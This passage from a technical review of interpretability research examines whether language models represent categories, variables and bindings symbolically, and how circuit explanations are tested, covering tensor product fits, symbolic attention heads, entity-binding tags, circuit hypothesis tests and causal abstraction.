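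*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) used a gentler change, adding a steering vector to the residual stream. Over the following layers, the difference between the altered and original activations shrank exponentially along the steering vector, so those layers must have cancelled some of what the researchers had added. The two activations also became more similar in direction, but this could happen without any cancellation, because the layers keep adding to both activations and a fixed difference becomes smaller relative to them.

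Such cancellation also happens without any intervention on the model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's contributions in five of seven model families. The average cosine similarity between those contributions was about −0.2, whereas it would be very close to zero for unrelated vectors with this many dimensions. The effect develops during training, and a layer cancels more when the previous one has contributed more. However, it cannot be the general cause of plateaus, because GPT-2 has plateaus without it, and Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in Phi models, which also lack it.

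Recovery is compatible with both a discrete and a continuous account. If the stable states are separate points, an activation moves to the nearest one wherever it is placed. If they form a continuous curve, an activation pushed off the curve returns to it, but one moved along the curve stays where it is. A push in a random direction is mostly off the curve, so the activation recovers in both cases. To tell the accounts apart, researchers have to move the activation along the variable in question and see whether it stays at intermediate values.

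### A proposed comparison of a category and a quantity

*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026), the closest precedent, compared numbers on either side of 10 and 100 in six models. The distance between two numbers' activations depended on the difference between their logarithms, plus an extra gap if they had different numbers of digits. Including this gap improved the fit at every layer in the main analysis. There was no such gap around 15, or between cold and hot temperatures. So a model can store a quantity with a break at one point and none at another. But the paper measured distances between activations for ordinary inputs, which don't show how later layers respond to a point between two activations.

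A proposed experiment would use sentences such as "The patient, a woman of 50, said that", which contain both a category and a quantity. Researchers would find a layer and a token after the age where patching changes the model's later answers about both the patient's sex and age. They would then choose two ages, perhaps 30 and 70, whose average activations are about as far apart as those for "man" and "woman". Two-digit ages avoid the breaks at 10 and 100, and taking the activations from a shared later token avoids comparing different last tokens.

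The researchers would then move the activation from one sex to the other and from one age to the other, keeping its length constant. For age, they would follow both a direct path and a curve through the averages for the ages in between. At each step they would record $r$ and the absolute size of the change after every later layer. For age, they could also compare the model's response to an activation altered to represent 50 with its response to a real sentence about a patient of 50, a check that isn't available for sex. Pairs of sentences with the same sex and age would show how much change comes from wording alone.

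| From man to woman | From 30 to 70 | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Two plateaus and a switch | Steady change that matches real ages | The model uses sex as a category and age as a quantity |
| Two plateaus and a switch | Two plateaus and a switch, even along the curve | Later layers sharpen both, so plateaus do not distinguish a category from a quantity |
| Two plateaus and a switch | Several small steps at the same ages on every path | The model divides age into ranges |
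| Steady change | Steady change that matches real ages | The model uses graded values for both at this layer |

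## Evidence for symbols, variables and binding

Language models can usually distinguish "red circle, blue square" from "blue circle, red square", "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", and 4 − 7 from 7 − 4. The two texts in each pair contain the same elements, so they would have the same activation if an activation were only the sum of the features a text mentions. Models must therefore also represent what goes with what. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

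One solution is a separate feature for every combination of noun and position, such as "cats as subject". The activation can then remain a plain sum, but 300 nouns in five positions would need 1,500 features, and none of them would help when a noun appears in a position for the first time. The symbolic alternative builds the vector for each combination from one vector for the noun and one for the position, so it needs only 305 vectors.

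### Binding by multiplication

Smolensky's tensor product representations describe a structure as a set of fillers, such as colours, each bound to a role, such as "colour of the circle". Binding a filler to a role means multiplying every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector, which gives a grid of numbers. The sum of the grids for all the pairs represents the structure.

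Suppose that red is $(1, 2)$ and blue is $(3, 1)$, while the circle's role is $(1, 1)$ and the square's is $(1, -1)$. A red circle and a blue square give

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

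Swapping the colours gives a different grid, with rows $(4, 2)$ and $(3, -1)$. To find the colour of the circle in the original grid, multiply the grid by the circle's role vector and divide by that vector's squared length, which is 2:

$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is red. The square's role vector gives $(3, 1)$, which is blue. This simple calculation works because the two role vectors are perpendicular, but an exact linear method exists whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

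An activation is a list rather than a grid, so a more general version passes the grid through a linear map $W$ and adds a constant $b$:

$$h = W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b .$$

Here $f_i \otimes r_i$ is the grid for filler $i$ and its role. The activation is still a sum with one vector for each pair, so this is compatible with the additive model. The new claim is that the vectors for the pairs are all built from two short lists. A filler vector could be a point on a curve, so the fillers do not have to be discrete. Evidence for roles and fillers therefore helps to show whether a model uses variables, but not whether their values are graded.

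### Fitting the formula to small networks

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary networks develop this structure without being designed to. For each network, they chose a list of fillers and a scheme for assigning roles, and trained the filler vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ to minimize the squared error in reconstructing the network's activations. They then replaced the real activations with the fitted ones and counted how often the network still produced the whole correct output.

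Their first networks copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. In most of them, an encoder turned the list into a single vector and a decoder produced the answer from it. The letters were the fillers, and the researchers compared five role schemes.

| Role scheme | Role of M in the list Q, M, Z, C | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | Second | 6 |
| Right to left | Third from last | 6 |
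| Both directions | Second and third from last | 21 |
| Neighbours | Between Q and Z | 729 |
| No structure | Present | 1 |

For ten gated recurrent units trained to reverse lists, the scheme with both directions preserved at least 99.98 per cent of the correct answers. Counting from the right worked nearly as well. Counting from the left is also a reasonable way to describe a list, but it worked poorly, which shows that the formula can fail to fit. The neighbour scheme also did worse than using both directions, despite having far more roles and so more parameters to adjust.

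The results were similar for MLPs, recurrent networks and two kinds of transformer. The scheme with both directions preserved an average of more than 99 per cent of answers in eleven of the twelve combinations of architecture and task, and 97.3 per cent in the other. The scheme with no structure failed on all three tasks. It fitted well only when McCoy and colleagues trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order does not matter.

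### Replacing a language model's activations

McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models' activations at the full stop after a list or sentence, because this is the first token at which the model has processed the whole list or sentence. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the text from this activation, then gave the decoder the fitted vectors instead. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder made no errors with either input.

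For more complicated sentences, the decoder did better with the fitted vectors than with the real activations. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy rose from 71 to 96 per cent. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real activations are approximately symbolic and that the formula captures the same structure more cleanly. But the formula is given the correct words and positions, so it can restore details that the real activation has lost. The result shows that the decoder can read the formula's format, but not that the real activation contains all the information in the fitted vector.

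These experiments also leave open whether the language model itself uses the structure. To find out, the researchers gave GPT-OSS six tasks: arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 × 3, syllogisms, short Python programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. They replaced the activations of the input tokens at all 25 layers they analysed, except for text that was the same in every prompt, and let the model write its answer.

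The most successful formula assumed that the activation at each token stores that token and every earlier one. A stored token's role depended on its own position in the structure of the task and on the position of the token whose activation stored it. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, "spy" has one role in the activation at "helped" and another in the activation at "poet". With this formula, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of its normal accuracy on every task. Its normal accuracy was 76 per cent on syllogisms, 94 per cent on passives and above 96 per cent on the rest. Formulas in which each activation stored only its own token did worse.

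The winning scheme had more roles than the other schemes on five of the six tasks, so part of its advantage could come from extra flexibility. On syllogisms, though, it won with fewer roles than a scheme based on word order (1,772 against 1,956).

The experiment gives better evidence of how the model stores a problem than of how it solves one. The formula adds one contribution for each token, so it has no term for a product such as −6 × 3, which depends on two numbers. The model could still multiply the numbers at the tokens it generates after the prompt, because the researchers did not intervene on those tokens.

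### Editing one part of a structure

If an activation is a sum of role-filler pairs, subtracting one pair and adding another should change just that part of the structure. With $v$ for the fitted vector of a pair, changing the last letter of the list Q, M, Z to U would mean

$$h(\text{Q, M, Z}) - v(\text{third: Z}) + v(\text{third: U}) \approx h(\text{Q, M, U}).$$

These edits worked almost perfectly in the letter networks that store a list in one vector. McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit in GPT-OSS, on 100 examples each, and got the intended answer 90.3 per cent of the time on average.

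| Edit to GPT-OSS's activations | Intended answer |
|---|---|
| Change a number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
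| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |

Editing the activation at a word was nearly enough to replace that word, but moving a word usually required editing the later tokens as well. A word's identity therefore seems to be stored mostly at that word, and its position in the structure across several tokens.

A further control tested whether the edits changed grammatical roles or only word order. Moving "popular" from "tutor" to "librarian" takes it from the fifth word to the eighth in both "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", but the grammatical change is different. If only word order mattered, an edit made for one sentence should work on the other. Edits worked 94 to 100 per cent of the time on the sentences they were made for. On the other sentence of the pair, they worked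 at most 7 per cent of the time when the sentences contained prepositional phrases, but up to 61 per cent when they contained relative clauses. Word order therefore explains some of the success with relative clauses.

None of these edits rules out a separate, arbitrary vector for every pair, because one could subtract and add such vectors in the same way. McCoy and colleagues checked this with two networks whose encodings they had set by hand, one using tensor products and the other using a random vector for each combination of letter and position. The formula fitted both. But when the researchers left some pairs out of the fitting, such as C in third place, the formula could predict the missing vectors only for the network with tensor products.

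They repeated the test on the trained networks, using the best score possible without systematic binding as the baseline. With $n$ missing pairs, a decoder could place the known items and guess how to arrange the rest, which succeeds once in $n!$ attempts. The formula clearly beat this baseline for every network except a transformer trained to interleave letters and GPT-OSS on arithmetic. To get these results, they often had to penalise the formula for using more dimensions than it needed. When they tuned this penalty for the full-stop activations of three language models, accuracy with five missing pairs was zero without it and 86 to 90 per cent with it. This test is the best evidence in the paper that models build the vectors for pairs from separate parts.

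### What a good approximation leaves open

A formula that passes this test may still include structure that the network lacks. For example, a scheme that counts from both ends can perfectly imitate a network that counts only from the left. The formula also covers a family of proposals for binding vectors, so a good fit does not identify which one a network uses. Nor does a good fit show how the network builds its activations. McCoy and colleagues aim to describe only the finished activations.

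In the grammar tasks, the researchers assigned roles such as "subject noun" themselves, so the formula starts with the sentence already analysed, whereas the model has to work out which noun is the subject. The mapping from formula to activations is quite flexible, so its success on pairs left out of the fitting is stronger evidence than its fit to the pairs used to fit it. A simple program could perform all of these tasks perfectly, which is not true of most things people do with language.

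McCoy and colleagues think their results best support Smolensky's 1988 position that networks approximate symbol systems without implementing them exactly. They point out that their edits usually worked but sometimes failed. Some failures may be mistakes that GPT-OSS would have made anyway, and others may come from an imperfect formula, so the failures alone do not show that the model's symbols are inexact.

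### Attention heads that handle variables

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested models on abstract rules. Models were given examples such as "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", then had to complete "ks ixe". The rule here is ABA, so the answer is "ks". Other prompts followed the rule ABB. The tokens were random, so a model could not rely on familiar combinations. Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly 95 per cent of the time after two examples.

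Yang and colleagues found three kinds of attention head, which act one after another:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the third token of each example with the two before it. They pass on the position of the matching token, which marks the third token as an A or a B.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads look back from the end of the prompt to these marks and predict which symbol comes next.
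3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the token that has this symbol in the unfinished example and copy it to the output.

To distinguish symbols from tokens, the researchers compared prompts in which the same token stood for different symbols. Both "ks ixe ks" and "ixe ks ks" end in "ks", but that final "ks" is an A in the first prompt and a B in the second. Patching the early and middle heads from one prompt to the other changed the predicted symbol, as the account requires. When the researchers disabled the heads of any one kind, starting with the most important, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. In control runs, they had to disable almost every head in the model to cause the same drop.

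The first step does not necessarily involve symbols. With only two rules, the mark on the third token might be a yes-or-no feature for "same as the first token", which is an ordinary atom with a clear function. The last step is harder to explain without symbols, because the model uses the mark to fetch whichever token is in the matching place, as a program uses a variable to fetch whatever value it holds.

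All nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models that Yang and colleagues tested had the three kinds of head and performed almost perfectly after ten examples. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads. Wessel found in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* that the three stages work before a model becomes accurate. Patching activations between prompts with different numbers of examples raised accuracy on one-example prompts from 17 to 88 per cent. Patches to the induction stage worked even when the prompts shared no tokens.

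The symbols still depend partly on the tokens. The outputs of the abstraction and induction heads were more alike when the prompts contained the same token. Yang and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell the two rules apart using these outputs. It was more than 98 per cent accurate on tokens it had never seen, so part of each output represents the rule independently of the tokens. The same three stages appeared in analogies between letter strings and between words, but the heads that mattered for word analogies overlapped little with those for the other tasks. Models may therefore have several specialised versions of this procedure instead of one general symbol processor.

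Transformers can also solve the task differently. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers only on the ABA and ABB rules. These networks developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two kinds. They stored the two tokens of the unfinished example in separate subspaces at the last position. Later layers seemed to rotate these subspaces depending on the rule, so that the right token was where the output is read. As with the circles for modular addition, finding the representation was not enough to identify the algorithm.

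### Following variables through a program

A stronger test of variables is whether a network can follow one variable to another. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer to find the value of a variable in a 17-line program. For example, it might have to find z in a program containing the lines "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q" among irrelevant assignments. Finding the value could take up to four steps. After training, the transformer answered correctly for more than 99.9 per cent of new programs.

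Wu and colleagues made a second version of each program with a different starting number, then patched activations from one version to the other. In most programs, the number moved along the chain from the right-hand side of one line to the right-hand side of the next, mainly between layers 6 and 9. The same attention head handled two of the steps, which suggests that the network uses a similar format at each.

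They then looked for where the residual stream holds numbers and variable names, selecting 10 principal components that predicted the number on a line and 26 that predicted the variable. Swapping only the number components between programs had the intended effect 92 per cent of the time, and swapping only the variable components did so 87 per cent of the time. The network therefore stores a variable and its value in the same activation, but in separately replaceable parts. A symbolic account predicts this separation, but an account with one atom for each pair, such as "b is 8", does not.

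The network also used a shortcut. Early in training it learned to answer with the number on the first line, which helped it reach 56 per cent accuracy. Wu and colleagues found that it kept this shortcut after learning to follow variables. When the answer was on the first line, the network still usually copied the number straight to the end of the prompt in an early layer, and it used the longer procedure mainly when the shortcut would fail. Its 99.9 per cent accuracy therefore came from both a general rule and the shortcut. The account of the rule is also incomplete, because in four-step programs patching traced the number only partway along the chain, even though the network still answered correctly.

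### Tags, positions and pointers

Language models also have to bind items that they meet in ordinary prompts, such as people and what they like. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models do this by adding matching tags to the two activations. If a person $e$ and an attribute $a$ belong to pair number $k$, their activations are roughly

$$h_{\text{person}} = e + t_E(k), \qquad h_{\text{attribute}} = a + t_A(k),$$

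where $t_E(k)$ and $t_A(k)$ are the two halves of the tag. Asked about the person, the model looks for the attribute with the matching half. The researchers found such tags in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families, and could move them from one task to another.

Adding a tag works here only because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token. Adding all the tagged words together would again give the same total for "red circle, blue square" and "blue circle, red square", since both contain the same four words and the same tags. A single activation that holds a whole sentence, like those at the full stops, therefore needs an operation closer to multiplication to record which colour goes with which shape.

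The tags are surprisingly continuous. Randomly chosen vectors did not work as tags, but points between two working tags, or beyond them on the same line, often did. The models distinguished distant tags easily but nearby ones poorly. In a classical symbol system, two labels are either the same or different, with no degrees of similarity.

Near misses also matter in longer prompts. Earlier studies, mostly of short lists, had concluded that models find a bound item by its position in the list. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested this in nine models with up to 20 groups of items. In a simple version, the first prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, then asks what Tim loves. In the second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers replaced the last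 token's activation in the first prompt with the one from the second. The model's answer to the first prompt then depends on what the new activation contains.

| What the patched activation contains | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|
| A position (second in the list) | Jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | Pie |

Near the beginning and end of a list of 20 groups, position almost completely determined the answer. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers in Gemma 2 2B, and many of the other answers were items close to the right position. For these middle groups, the model relied more on the name in the question or on the pointer.

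The pointer is necessary because a token can only take in information from earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "Tim" cannot contain "tea", so to answer "Who loves tea?" the model must obtain a pointer to Tim and then follow it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the patched activation held a pointer or the answer itself by patching from prompts whose answer did not appear in the original list. The model did not give the absent answer, but it did when they patched one layer later, after the model had retrieved the item.

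They combined the three kinds of retrieval in a formula for the score of item $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\big(i;\, i_P,\, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}.$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the items indicated by the position, the name and the pointer. The first term is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ depends on the position, while the other two each add to the score of exactly one item. On held-out cases in Gemma 2 2B, the similarity between the formula's predictions and the model's output probabilities was 0.95, where 1 means identical. Replacing the bell curve with a sharp peak lowered this to about 0.85. Using the sharp peak without the other two terms gave 0.44, worse than treating all the items as equally likely (0.50). When the model retrieves an item, it thus combines a graded positional signal with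 two signals that behave much more like symbols.

### Near-discrete grammar

Boleda claims, based on a review of interpretability research, that much of grammar is near-discrete. Grammar is a natural place to look for discreteness because it has many categories with only a few values. For example, an English verb in the present tense takes either a singular or a plural form. Boleda concedes that the definition of "near-discrete" is fuzzy and that the argument rests on an initial definition and many examples, so the review gives no threshold for deciding whether an encoding is near-discrete.

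When McCoy and colleagues edited GPT-OSS to move a relative clause from a plural object to a singular subject, the verb inside the clause also had to change from plural to singular. Other sentences required the reverse. The edits produced the intended sentence 95.8 per cent of the time. At the full stops, however, roles based on word order fitted the activations better than grammatical roles did. A model may therefore represent grammatical structure clearly while it is changing a sentence's grammar, but store the finished sentence mainly as words in order.

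A model can represent near-discrete categories without symbols. The Pythia circuit for relative clauses, for example, used features that seemed to track singular and plural nouns, and a list of atoms can include such features. Variables become necessary when the model has to apply the same operation to whatever noun fills a role.

### When the content or length changes

A rule such as "repeat the first item" should work whatever the items are. Li and Webb tested when networks learn such a rule and when they instead associate particular tokens with roles. They subtracted the average activation for an A at the third token and added the average for a B, or the reverse, and measured how often the answer changed to the one the other rule would give. They usually measured this "flip rate" when a network first reached 95 per cent accuracy.

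More varied training data led networks to develop symbols. The flip rate was near zero with 200 training examples and 100 per cent with 100,000. With two rules, it was 5 per cent for a vocabulary of 100 tokens and close to 100 per cent for 500 or more. Adding eight more rules while keeping the vocabulary at 100 tokens raised it from 5 to 95 per cent. Networks with small vocabularies also developed symbols if training continued long after they had solved the task.

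In another set of experiments, some tokens had fixed roles, appearing only as A or only as B during training. All the networks did well on new examples of the same kind, but the flip rate fell from 98 per cent when no tokens had fixed roles to almost zero when all of them did. When Li and Webb then reversed the roles, networks with fully fixed roles failed if their vocabulary had 100 tokens but succeeded if it was larger. Ordinary test accuracy had not revealed this difference. Plain MLPs behaved much like the transformers, so the symbols do not come from the transformer's design.

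The same distinction may explain how McCoy and colleagues could find compositional activations in nearly every network when earlier experiments had often found that networks handle new combinations poorly. In 2020, for example, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen showed that a network trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when the word was an object. This is close to the failure that Fodor and Pylyshyn expected of networks without classical structure. McCoy and colleagues left pairs out when they fitted their formula, but not when they trained the networks. Their test therefore shows that a network's vectors for familiar combinations follow a pattern, but not that the network will extend the pattern to combinations absent from its training.

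Length causes a different kind of failure. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences between the items in a list, up to 500 tokens at a time. Gemma 2 2B behaved much the same even when this made the prompt ten times as long. But with 10,000 tokens of padding, the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the signal from the name in the question also weakened. By contrast, a variable in a conventional program keeps its value however many irrelevant lines come before its next use.

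## How to test a circuit account against its alternatives

The three kinds of attention head that complete "ks ixe" with "ks" form a circuit. According to the account of how they work, these heads produce the answer, the rest of the model contributes nothing essential, and each head does what its name describes. Any of these claims could be false. The rest of the model might succeed without the heads, the heads might fail without the rest of the model, or a head that supposedly marks a token as an A might only detect repetition.

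### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) treats a model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and its edges carry each node's output to the later nodes that take it as input. A circuit is a set of edges that connects the model's input to its output.

To run a circuit alone, researchers have to replace the activations on the edges outside it. They can use zeros, averages over many prompts, or activations from a similar prompt that lacks the crucial information. For example, GPT-2 small tends to complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a two-digit number above 73. If the edges outside the circuit carry activations from the same sentence with 1901 in place of 1973, information about the 1973 start date can reach the output only through the circuit.

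In 2023 Kevin Wang and others proposed three criteria for judging the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John. A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the whole model on the task. It is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if it includes nothing else. Shi and colleagues measure faithfulness as

$$F(M,C)=\mathbb{E}\,\big|\,s(M(x),y)-s(C(x),y)\,\big|^k ,$$

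where $s$ scores the output of the model $M$ or the circuit $C$ on prompt $x$ with correct answer $y$, and $k$ is 1 or 2. Lower values mean a more faithful circuit.

A circuit can be faithful and minimal but incomplete. If a model has two routes to an answer, each sufficient alone, a circuit containing only one of them is incomplete because the model still answers correctly when that route is removed. All three criteria assess only which edges matter, so the scores would be the same whether an edge carried a discrete atom, a position on a curve or a symbol.

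### Six circuits under test

Shi and colleagues turned the criteria into three strict statistical tests:

1. **Equivalence.** Run the model and the circuit on each prompt and note which scores higher. If they are equally good, each should win about half the time. The circuit fails if the data show that its share of wins lies outside the range from 40 to 60 per cent.
2. **Independence.** Replace the activations on the circuit's edges and keep the rest of the model. If the circuit held everything relevant, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's scores. The researchers measured how strongly the two lists of scores depend on each other, then shuffled one list many times to see how much dependence arises by chance. The circuit fails if the real dependence is unusually strong.
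3. **Minimality.** Remove one edge and record how much the circuit's score changes. For comparison, add a random path to the circuit and remove one of the new edges, which presumably does nothing. The circuit fails if removing one of its own edges does not clearly matter more than removing such random edges.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a tool that compiles programs into transformers, so their true circuits were known. Other researchers had found the remaining four in trained transformers.

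| Circuit | Task | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, proportion | Find the share of x's in the input | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, reversal | Reverse a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Complete "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley" | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Give the next variable name in a description of a Python function | Fail | Fail | Pass |
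| Indirect object | Complete the sentence about Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Give a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

No circuit from a trained model passed all three tests, and the two from GPT-2 small, the largest model tested, passed none. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test did not detect a difference, which is more likely with few prompts. The researchers did not measure how often their tests miss a real difference.

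Two easier tests compare a circuit with random ones. To pass the sufficiency test, a circuit must be more faithful than at least 90 per cent of random circuits, with 95 per cent confidence. With a sample of 100 random circuits, this means beating at least 96. The indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits beat random circuits 90 per cent as large as the whole model, and the other two beat random circuits 30 per cent as large. In the partial-necessity test, knocking out each of the four circuits did more harm than knocking out random edges from outside it. The published circuits are therefore far from arbitrary, but about half the edges of the Greater-Than circuit and a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit could be removed with little loss of faithfulness.

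One result casts doubt on the knockout method itself. For the two GPT-2 circuits, replacing the whole model's activations with those from another prompt did less harm than replacing only the circuit's. Replacing activations with zeros did not produce this pattern. Later layers may work better with a consistent set of activations from the wrong prompt than with a mixture from two prompts. If so, the harm from replacing only the circuit's activations is partly due to the mismatch between the two sets.

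### Many explanations of one small network

Even if a circuit passes every test, other circuits might pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted these alternatives in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by training networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

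They found 85 circuits in this network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to label its neurons as logic gates so that the labels always matched the activations. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that behaved like each algorithm's variables. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to match their variables to groups of neurons.

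The median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one candidate. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, so a language model that performs many tasks may have fewer competing explanations. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s.

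Having several explanations of a model may not bother researchers who mainly want to predict or control it, but it matters a great deal to anyone asking whether the model uses discrete features or a continuous quantity. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a small network. Their methods differed so much that nobody could compare the results directly. A third study later showed that each account was partly right.

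### Scores that depend on the measurement

Even when two circuits are the same size, the wrong one can get the higher faithfulness score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) points out that replacing activations outside a circuit also changes the circuit's inputs. A circuit may therefore score well because it is robust to those changes rather than because it does what the model normally does.

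One study compared pairs of circuits made by swapping some edges or heads of a known circuit for others. It scored faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the model's, then checked on new prompts which circuit gave better answers. On the Greater-Than task, the circuit with worse answers had the higher faithfulness score in 4.4 per cent of pairs when the missing edges carried activations from other prompts, and in 53.4 per cent when they carried zeros. When the worse circuit scored higher with zeros, it was on average 25.5 percentage points less accurate. Among circuits that four automatic search methods had found in language models, the worse one scored higher in 13 to 24 per cent of pairs, using activations from other prompts.

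Some of these reversals come from different definitions of "worse". Suppose a model gives two names probabilities of 55 and 45 per cent. A circuit that gives them 49 and 51 per cent has nearly the right probabilities but the wrong answer, while one that gives 95 and 5 per cent has the right answer but very different probabilities. A researcher could reasonably prefer either. The check on new prompts also replaces activations outside the circuit, so it does not test the circuit in its normal surroundings. However, a difference of 25 points is too large to attribute to a few close calls. Restoring some of the model's original signals also reversed 96 of 100 selected errors, which supports the view that the replacements partly cause the errors.

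*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) showed that the method of comparison can decide whether two models appear to share a circuit. Sheng and Fu trained transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs, then compared an ordinary transformer with one in which 75 per cent of the weights were zero. The ten most important heads in the two models overlapped considerably. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random instead of by a fixed rule, which can select the same heads in both models whatever those heads do. The connections between components overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than a random baseline.

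Other findings held up better. Some proofs required the model to combine two rules that it could also use separately. Disabling the components found only in the circuits for these combined proofs lowered accuracy on them but had little effect on simpler proofs. Because this result comes from the model's behavior after the components are disabled, it does not depend on how researchers count the overlap between circuits.

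### Causal abstraction and unlimited maps

An account of a circuit in terms of variables is more informative than a list of edges, and researchers use causal abstraction to test it. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a map between their states under which changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

To check this, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source. An invertible map $\varphi$ rewrites each activation $h$ so that one block of numbers stands for the variable. The researcher puts the source's block into the base's activation and maps the result back:

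$$h'=\varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi_{\text{variable}}(h_{\text{source}}),\ \varphi_{\text{rest}}(h_{\text{base}})\big).$$

The network continues from $h'$, and its output should match the output the algorithm gives when the algorithm's variable takes the source's value. The share of matches is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Wu and colleagues similarly swapped the number components between two programs. In most such work, $\varphi$ is linear.

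*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without that restriction, under fairly weak conditions, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task. This is because the map itself can perform the computation that the account attributes to the network.

An invented network that does a simplified version of one of their tasks illustrates this. The network takes four letters and answers yes if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. In the algorithm, $v_1$ is $+1$ if the first two letters are equal and $-1$ if they are not, and $v_2$ is defined the same way for the last two. The answer is $y=v_1v_2$, where $+1$ means yes.

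Now suppose that a network looks up the answer in a table, so that its activation contains only $y$ and a serial number $n$ for the input. Later layers read only $y$. Nothing in the activation separately represents whether the first pair is equal. But one can choose the map

$$\varphi(y,n)=\big(y\,v_2(n),\ n\big),$$

where $v_2(n)$ is the value of $v_2$ for input $n$. Since $y\,v_2=v_1v_2^2=v_1$, the first number is now exactly $v_1$.

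Suppose the base is AABC, with $v_1=+1$, $v_2=-1$ and $y=-1$, and the source is ABCC, with $v_1=-1$. According to the algorithm, putting the source's $v_1$ into the base should change the answer to $(-1)(-1)=+1$. In the network, the map turns $(-1,n)$ into $(+1,n)$, the swap makes it $(-1,n)$, and mapping back gives $(+1,n)$. The network answers yes, as predicted, and it will match the algorithm in every other case too. However, the map did the multiplication by $v_2$, and the same method would also appear to find a variable for whether the first letter is a vowel.

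The theorem assumes that no two inputs share an activation at any layer. It also assumes that there are countably many inputs, that each layer has some activation leading to each possible answer, and that the network has enough parts to match the order of the algorithm's steps. Sutter and colleagues argue that language models come close to meeting these conditions.

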